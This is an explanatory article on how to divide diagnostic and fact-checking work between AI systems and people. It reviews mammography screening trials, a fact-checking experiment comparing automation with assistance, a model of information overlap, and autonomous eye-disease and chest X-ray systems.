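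| Old cases (sensitivity / specificity) | AI alone | Radiologists | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, one German radiologist | 84.6% / 91.3% | 87.2% / 93.4% | 89.8% / 94.3% |
| CoDoC, British double reading | 64.9% / 93.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| CoDoC, one American radiologist | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

In all three studies, the AI alone did worse than the radiologists, but dividing the cases between them did at least as well as the radiologists alone on both measures. In the German simulation, the AI correctly cleared 63% of the women without a radiologist reading their scans. In the British one, readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. An AI can therefore be useful before it is good enough to replace anyone, provided its confidence indicates which cases it judges reliably.

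The sensitivities aren't comparable between rows. The British figures cover every cancer found within 39 months, including many that nobody could have seen at screening. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that double reading had found, so detecting a cancer that both radiologists missed didn't raise their AI's measured sensitivity. The American test set contained only about 30 cancers.

CoDoC's developers also tested it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using 23,954 people screened in Bangladesh. Dividing the cases between AI and reader improved on three of the systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. It didn't improve on the other two, which were the most accurate. Even when the developers fitted the rule to the test cases themselves, it barely did better than those two systems working alone. When an AI is better than the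 reader at every level of its confidence, no rule based only on confidence can find cases worth deferring to the reader, though a rule that also used the patient's history might.

These simulations are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since tried dividing the work in running programmes.

### A "normal" label and a safety net in Germany

Vara, the company behind the German simulation, turned its approach into a product. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of that product at 12 German screening sites with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

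The product labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, which it did for 57% of women. It also has a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judges one of these clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The safety net is a form of judging first, limited to cases where the AI is confident that the radiologist has missed something. In the simulation the AI decided its confident cases alone, but in PRAIM radiologists still read every examination and made every decision.

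With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). But the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations labelled "normal" and then switched to their old software for the others, partly because the new software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

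The results depend heavily on the statistical correction. Before correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the other group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and a smaller lead in cancers found than it had afterward (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000). The correction accounts for which radiologists read each examination and whether the AI had labelled it normal. It passed several checks, including a test for an effect where none should exist, but a randomized trial wouldn't have needed it.

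In PRAIM, radiologists who disagreed with the AI saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds on 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Radiologists may take an alert more seriously when it is rare and points to a particular spot. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to cancers.

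Overriding the "normal" label was much less productive. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite this label, and 20 of them had cancer. By the earlier formula, those recalls were worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Reading every examination labelled "normal" once, at the average of 39 seconds each, also took about 84 hours per cancer found, and two readings would take twice that.

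Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI. The increase in cancers found would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. This is the strongest argument in PRAIM for selective automation, but the calculation was retrospective and can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

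More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of this type rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether finding the extra cancers reduces interval cancers.

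### One reader instead of two in Sweden

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial have already counted interval cancers. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

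The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher. They were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
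| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

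Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, rose mostly because screening found more cancers. The figures imply that it found about 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the ducts, unlike in PRAIM.

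MASAI is good evidence that a programme can replace most second readings without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about why, because the trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of assistance. The AI both reduced the number of readers and marked suspicious areas for the remaining ones.

### Clearing women without a reader

The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm compared AI as a single reader with double reading. It included 55,581 women in 2021 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram separately, so the researchers could work out what any combination of them would have found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the rates for each combination.

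| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| AI alone | 246 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 3.1% |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. In the study, AI alone could clear women, but radiologists still met to discuss mammograms on which the readers had disagreed. The results therefore don't show how AI would perform if it also decided on recalls by itself.

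These figures also show what a radiologist adds to the AI, which few studies measure. Adding one radiologist found 15 more cancers but required 55,581 readings and led to about 695 more recalls, or one extra cancer for every 3,700 readings and 46 recalls. Leaving aside the work of reading, adding the radiologist is better than using the AI alone if a missed cancer is more than about 45 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would accept that, since an unnecessary recall usually means some worry and a few more tests. Automating all the reading might therefore match current practice but still be worse than the best available combination of radiologists and AI.

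A Spanish trial published in March 2026 went further in removing people from the reading of mammograms. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot's team in Córdoba studied 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, mammograms that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer.

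The researchers assessed every examination under both the AI strategy and ordinary double reading, so no woman went without a human reading. This account comes from *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. Using both methods protected the women. It also made the test stricter, because any cancer that the AI rated low-risk but the ordinary readers found counted against the AI strategy.

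Leaving mammograms unread can't by itself find more cancers, so the increase in cancers found must have come from chance or from the higher-risk mammograms, which radiologists read with the AI's help. A programme that gave radiologists the same help but still had them read every mammogram might have found slightly more cancers, with far more work. The increase appeared only with two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, both cancers found and recalls stayed about the same.

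The live studies differ in how much they can say about full automation.

| Study | Who read mammograms that the AI rated low-risk | How the comparison worked | Was AI alone tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, with the label visible to those using the AI software | Radiologists chose when to use AI | No |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Random assignment | No |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists, and the AI separately | Every woman had all three readings | Yes, for clearing women |
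| Spanish trial | Nobody under the AI strategy, two radiologists for comparison | Every woman was assessed both ways | Only on low-risk mammograms |

MASAI and PRAIM show that dividing the work can match or improve on double reading. They can't show that it beats full automation, because neither recorded how well the AI would have done without a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations, and found that using AI to sort mammograms kept the number of cancers found about the same, reduced recalls by 11% and cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. They excluded results for AI alone from the pooling because they saw no clinical equivalent, so their pooled results can't make the comparison with full automation either.

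### When people settle the disagreements

Programmes can also keep double reading and replace one of the two radiologists with AI. People then have to settle the disagreements, which brings back the problem of people overriding the AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with old mammograms from 45,602 women in London. When the programme's rules required a further opinion, pairs of readers decided whether to recall the woman, a step known as arbitration.

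The AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It halved the number of ordinary readings but required 53% more arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time falls by 40%.

The arbitrating readers dismissed most of the flags that could have led to earlier detection of cancer. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration. For cancers found at the next screening, three years later, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%.

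The arbitrators may still have been right to overrule as often as they did. Arbitration cancelled about 3,860 unnecessary recalls and about 117 recalls of women who had or later developed cancer. This trade-off is worthwhile unless a missed cancer is more than about 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Without arbitration, the programme would have recalled about one in eight healthy women.

The AI was also sometimes right by luck. Warren and colleagues looked at 84 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrating readers had cleared. For 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who looks there and finds nothing has no good reason to recall the woman. But in 24 cases the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, so readers could have found some cancers earlier by making better use of its output.

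### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed a general version of this approach in a July 2025 commentary. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI, radiologists* summarizes their argument. To avoid both automation bias and automation neglect, Rajpurkar and Topol suggest giving each side separate work, in one of three ways:

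- The AI goes first, for example by collecting the relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

The breast-screening studies and the rule that gave the AI about half of the chest X-rays mainly support dividing cases. When the AI only collects records or drafts the report, the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. That may save time, but it doesn't help if the AI's diagnosis is better. Having the radiologist and the AI share the remaining cases also brings back assistance for the images on which the AI's confidence is likely to be low.

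Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that sells radiology AI, expects hospitals to switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre might have the AI go first at night and the radiologist go first when teaching. This flexibility is sensible in practice but makes the results hard to evaluate, as in PRAIM, where radiologists switched software according to the AI's label.

Another objection is that radiologists may read differently once the AI has removed the easy cases. In PRAIM, 6.2 women per 1,000 had cancer, compared with about 14 per 1,000 among the examinations the AI did not label "normal". A radiologist who received only those examinations should therefore start by assuming that cancer is more than twice as likely, and recall women on weaker evidence. A radiologist who didn't adjust would recall too few women, and one who treated every remaining case as suspicious might recall too many.

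The size of this shift depends on the design. Leibig and colleagues expected cancer to be about as common among the deferred cases as in the whole population, because their system removed the obvious cancers as well as the obviously healthy women. If a programme removes only the low-risk cases, cancer will be more common among those that remain. None of the large studies has tested how radiologists would read if they saw only the remaining cases for months, without the many normal images they are used to.

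The rule for dividing cases can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI in the British health service. On old cases, the AI alone found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data had changed enough that they needed to reset its cut-off. Without resetting it, a system for dividing cases could send far too many women to radiologists, or clear women it shouldn't.

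Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms is a weak safeguard. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations labelled "normal". At that rate, they would find about two cancers in a sample of 10,000. If the AI began missing twice as many, they would find three or four, and the difference would be too small to notice. A programme could detect some changes sooner by tracking how many mammograms the AI clears each week, but it would learn about most missed cancers only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

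## A fact-checking experiment that tests automation against assistance

The MASAI breast-screening trial couldn't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of assistance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested automation and assistance separately and together, with people checking whether statements were true. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.

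The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read short statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each one was to be true. About 65% of the statements were true, and an answer above 50% counted as "true". Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer, and learned the correct answer after every statement.

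The AI was GPT-4o, then a leading model, and it had no internet access. Participants could therefore look up facts that it couldn't, which gave them a kind of contextual information. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true or false, recorded the probability it gave to each of those words, and calibrated those probabilities.

### When to automate a case

Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. If *x* is 81%, the AI alone answers "true" and is right 81% of the time. If *x* is 24%, it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is whichever is larger, *x* or 1 − *x*, so the most accurate way to divide the cases is:

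automate if *V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and otherwise give the case to a person

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. The researchers estimated *V*(*x*) from these judgments.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see it are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
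| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. At 50% the AI is only guessing, so giving 100 such statements to people instead of the AI gains 12 right answers. Automating 100 statements at 81% gains two right answers.

Ideal readers never do worse than the AI, so the rule would never choose automation over them. Leaving aside the cost of people's time, the only reason to automate here is that people misuse the AI's output. The overall averages don't show this misuse, because participants who saw the AI's output were right on 73.5% of statements and the AI alone was right on 73.3%.

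A designer can also use *V*(*x*) to predict the accuracy of untested arrangements, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not on how the system produced it. For example, participants who can't see the AI's figures know only that about 65% of the statements are true, so they should be right about 67% of the time.

The same method can estimate how much accuracy people lose when a display leaves out detail. Suppose the AI puts half of a batch of statements at 24% and the other half at 81%. People who see those figures are right on 76% of the batch. If the display gives the average, about 52%, for every statement, they are right on 62% to 64%. But among statements the AI puts between 33% and 69%, people's accuracy varies much less with the AI's figure, so hiding it should reduce their accuracy only slightly.

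### Comparing the arrangements

In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements, in random order. The researchers had set the arrangements in August, in an amendment to their registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

In one arrangement, participants saw one of three values, 24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for a range of AI probabilities. Some risk tools for pre-trial release use similarly broad categories. Two other arrangements used selective automation. In one, participants saw the AI's probability for each statement left to them. In the other, they knew only that 57% of those statements were true.

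| Who decides | Accuracy | Expected from first stage | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% | 67.3% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 73.5% | 45 seconds |
| People who see the three-level signal | 72.5% | 73.2% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone (full automation) | 73.3% | | None |
| Selective automation, AI's probability hidden | 74.7% | 74.8% | 16 seconds |
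| Selective automation, AI's probability shown | 74.9% | 75.1% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

Selective automation with the AI's probability shown beat full automation by 1.6 points, more than chance would explain, so people did add something. Nearly all of that gain came from letting people decide the uncertain statements. Also showing them the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

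These results mostly support automation. People who saw the AI's output on every statement did no better than the AI alone, and the most accurate arrangement automated more than half of the statements. The case for redesigning the display is weaker. The three-level signal did about as well as the exact probability, and showing the AI's output clearly helped only when people had to decide every statement, by about 3.4 points. An organization that requires a human decision in every case should therefore show the AI's output, and a simple version would probably be enough.

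Selective automation also cut human time by 55% with the AI's probability shown and 64% with it hidden, compared with showing people the probability on every statement. Full automation takes no human time. For every 1,000 statements, selective automation with the probability hidden gets 14 more right than full automation and takes about four and a half hours of people's time, or 19 minutes for each extra right answer. Showing the probability gets two more right and takes another 67 minutes.

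Breast-screening researchers have worried that people may read cases differently once an AI has removed the easy ones. In this experiment, participants who received only the uncertain statements did about as well as *V*(*x*) predicted. But they knew what share of those statements were true, and they judged only eight in a row, whereas a radiologist would read such cases for months.

The researchers also checked whether stronger and weaker participants should receive different cases. Separate ranges for the two groups would have raised the best arrangement's predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The gain may be different for professionals, whose skills could vary more.

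The scores treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If calling a false statement true were twice as bad as calling a true statement false, the AI alone should answer "true" only above 67%, and its most doubtful cases would be near 67% instead of 50%. People might then be most useful in a different range, and researchers would have to count each kind of error separately to find it. The statements were also politically neutral, and people may resist an AI's verdict more when a claim matters to them.

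### Why people overrode a confident AI

Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that participants sometimes overrode the AI even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true. They may have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much, and the two mistakes need different remedies.

Overconfidence seems to explain most of the loss. Participants were wrong 29% of the time when they were certain that a statement was false, and 16% of the time when they were certain that it was true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that combining the evidence ideally would have raised participants' accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and correcting only their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1.

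The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6 in the odds equation from the chest X-ray experiment, where an ideal reader would give both a weight of 1. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, and a participant finds evidence in a web search that should multiply the odds by 2.5.

| Weights | Resulting probability | Answer |
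|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 38% | False |
| Participant | 59% | True |
| Participant who gives the AI its proper weight | 52% | True |
| Participant who gives their own evidence its proper weight | 45% | False |

Trusting the AI more doesn't change this participant's answer, but a more modest view of their own evidence does.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, suggest that overconfidence may affect both a person's first estimate and how much weight the person gives that estimate after seeing the AI's recommendation.

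Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. They gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. They haven't tested this explanation. They also didn't preregister their analysis of overconfidence, which assumes that all participants combined evidence in the same way.

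If the explanation is right, a course that encourages people to trust the AI would do little for amateurs, who need to learn how often they are wrong. Feedback alone may not quickly teach them this. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement and were still overconfident overall, although 30 or 40 statements may be too few to learn from.

A designer could try to offset people's stubbornness by exaggerating the AI's confidence, such as by showing 75% as 100%. The researchers calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for unexaggerated figures.

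Seeing the AI's output also made participants work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. Across all statements, they spent 8% less time than they did without the AI, and they clicked the search link on 37% of statements instead of 42%. The researchers estimate that this made participants' own judgments, before they took the AI's into account, only 0.1 points less accurate on average. The loss was 2.7 points when the AI's probability was below 25%, but under selective automation people don't judge those statements anyway.

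### Help that brings new evidence

A better display of the AI's probability could not have improved much on selective automation. Statistically combining participants' probabilities with the AI's gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the best arrangement the researchers tested. Most of the remaining errors came from what neither the participants nor the AI knew, so a redesign that helps people find new evidence could still reduce them.

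In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers to users. Their fact-checking AI searched the web, produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence and took the most common one. It used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, while a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

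Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. The only one that clearly helped displayed the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. People did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. When the display combined the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, people did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong.

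In a later round, dividing the sentences and showing people this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 points above AI alone. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The result may also exaggerate the gain because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they tested it.

By a third wave of experiments, people's unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and a display with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that helps new fact-checkers may therefore need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

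This supports redesign more strongly than the experiment with Wikipedia statements does. But the redesign worked only after the AI had taken over judging about 85% of the sentences. When people judged every sentence, they didn't outperform the AI even with assistance.

### What a stronger AI leaves for people to do

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best arrangement would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models in mid-2026. They ran Sol on 5,000 of the statements and, instead of recruiting new participants, assumed that people would be as accurate at each AI probability as they had been in the first stage.

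| AI | AI alone | People see its probability on every statement | Best division | Share decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, people would still be expected to beat Sol on 13.9% of statements. But dividing the work between people and Sol would improve on full automation by only 0.4 points (calculated before rounding), compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Sol puts few statements near 50%, where people have the largest advantage. Most of the statements left to people are near 33% or 69%, where they do barely better than the AI. It would take about 35 human judgments to gain one additional right answer, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

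Having a person decide every case also loses more accuracy when the AI is better. Showing people GPT-4o's output on every statement would be slightly more accurate than using GPT-4o alone, but doing the same with Sol would lower accuracy by 3.4 points compared with using Sol alone.

The projection probably overstates what people could add. GPT-4o had no internet access, so a participant could use a quick search to settle many of the statements it was unsure about. Sol has already searched, so the statements it still puts at 50% are likely ones that a search doesn't settle, and people may be right on far fewer than 62% of them. On the other hand, people might follow a model more readily if they knew how accurate it was, which would reduce the 3.4-point loss.

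Errors in the database are another problem. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous for 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol makes fewer real mistakes than its score implies, leaving even less for people to correct.

An experiment with another recent model also found little gain from dividing the work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, long reading passages and the detection of deception. The AI answered 68.9% of questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of participants. Dividing the questions between the AI and participants by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, but the experiment was far too small to distinguish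 that gain from zero.

On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and people were right, so perfectly dividing the questions between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. Those questions were hard to find because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The participants had no special expertise, although some questions involved graduate-level science. Specialists might have corrected more errors, but a system would still need a way to identify which questions to send them.

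### How overlap affects the choice

Amin and colleagues offer a theory of how the best arrangement changes as an AI improves. It depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The theory assumes the person double-counts this shared information.

The theory measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let *c* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's own information, *a* that of the AI's, and *λ* the overlap. The average squared errors are then:

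- person alone: 1/(*c* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*c* + *a*)
- person using the AI: 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *c* + *h* + *a*

The term with *λ* is the cost of overlap. It disappears when the person and the AI have entirely different information. The best arrangement is the one with the smallest error. If *c* and *h* are equal, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Person should work without the AI | Person should use the AI | AI should decide alone |
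|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Until the AI has 2.6 times the person's precision | After that |
| 60% | Until the AI has 0.4 times the person's precision | From 0.4 to 1.2 times | Above 1.2 times |
| 90% | Until the AI matches the person | Never | After that |

When overlap is high, showing the AI's answer never helps, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. When overlap is low, assistance remains worthwhile until the AI is much better than the person. In every row, a good enough AI should decide alone, because the person keeps double counting.

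The fact-checkers probably had little overlap with GPT-4o. Among statements that were equally true or equally false, their probabilities correlated only 0.13 to 0.20 with the AI's. On this theory, assistance should have stayed ahead of automation until the AI was far better than people. But in the experiment, the AI alone had already caught up with assisted people when it was about 4 points ahead of unassisted people. Overconfidence, which the theory doesn't include, may explain the difference.

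The overlap between an AI and the people using it can change when the AI gains a new source. Web search gave Sol the source that fact-checkers had been relying on, so it probably increased both the overlap and Sol's accuracy. Both changes favour automation. A medical AI that learned from measurements physicians can't interpret would overlap less with physicians, which would keep assistance useful for longer.

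Developers can also reduce overlap by training AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend. Moehring made a similar suggestion to Krass. An AI trained this way might be less accurate alone than one trained for overall accuracy, but more useful to the person it assists.

Overlap also limits how far *V*(*x*) can be used in other fields. Suppose a person and an AI have all the same information. When the AI's own estimate is 50%, the person is guessing too. But if a system combines equal numbers of true and false statements that the AI can correctly classify, and displays 50% for all of them, the person will get every one right. The person's accuracy can therefore be either 50% or 100% at the same displayed probability.

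For the fact-checkers, the largest gap between prediction and result was only 1.6 points, on the statements they judged without the AI. This gap probably arose because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. Radiologists and an AI looking at the same X-ray share much more information than the fact-checkers and their AI did, so the predictions could be much further off. A hospital would need to test a proposed division of work on its own radiologists before relying on it.

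## Systems that decide without a human reader

In a few places, AI already decides cases without a person. A test for diabetic eye disease, software that reports normal chest X-rays and a chatbot that renews prescriptions had to meet different conditions before they could decide alone, but none had to outperform a person using the AI.

### An eye test in primary care clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect it from photographs of the eye. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the software as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software gives a result without a specialist looking at the images.

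The authorization was based on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference standard, using more detailed images than the system used, taken by certified photographers.

| Measure | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
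| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Patients with readable images | | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) |

About 24% of participants had more than mild disease. At that rate, the test would flag about 279 of every 1,000 people with readable images, and 208 of those flags would be correct. It would clear the other 721, including about 30 who have more than mild disease.

The software couldn't give a result for about 4% of patients. It checks the quality of each image so that staff can retake poor ones, and patients whose images are still unreadable need to see a specialist. This form of deferral works only if they go. If unreadable images are as common among people with the disease as among other patients, and no one with unreadable images sees a specialist, the share of cases the test finds falls from 87% to 84%.

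The trial compared AI alone with the reading centre and had no group of physicians who used the AI's output, so it can't show whether an assisted reader would have done better. But many of these clinics have nobody who can read a retinal photograph, and patients often don't go to a specialist elsewhere. If half of them never go, even a perfect specialist would miss half of the disease. The case for automation here is that it reaches people no reader would have examined, although those it flags must still attend a follow-up appointment.

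The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. Later products have taken the same approach. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study at eight primary care sites of a version with a cheaper handheld camera. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a competing product on more than 1,200 patients, again comparing it with expert graders.

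### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to report chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest, so this is selective automation, as in the Spanish trial in which nobody read low-risk mammograms.

*First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays* describes how a hospital introduces Oxipit's software in stages. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could safely report. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check its reports on new patients before it starts reporting alone. Before certification, the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites. Oxipit estimates that it can automate 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reporting.

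Studies of the cases ChestLink misses have all used past X-rays. The Danish results come from AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* and Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The British results come from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The Finnish results come from *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance*, published by the system's maker, Oxipit. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

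| Study | X-rays or reports | Share of normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 28% | About 10 of 130, none a major mistake |
| Finland, primary care | 9,579 | 36% | About 10 of 1,700, none critical |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | 26.5% | 426 of 9,821, of which 15 clinically significant |

In the Danish study, ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, nearly 27 points higher than that of the radiologists' reports. That comparison overstates the software's advantage, because every abnormal X-ray it doesn't clear counts as caught, and it also left 72% of the normal ones uncleared. Radiologists would also miss very few abnormal X-rays if they called that many normal ones abnormal.

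In the British figures, any disagreement with the original report counts as a possible miss, but the original report is sometimes wrong. When the Finnish researchers had X-rays read again, the number they considered normal rose from 4,451 to 4,644. Some of the 426 British disagreements may therefore be cases that ChestLink got right. But comparing ChestLink with the original report can't identify disease that both ChestLink and the clinician missed.

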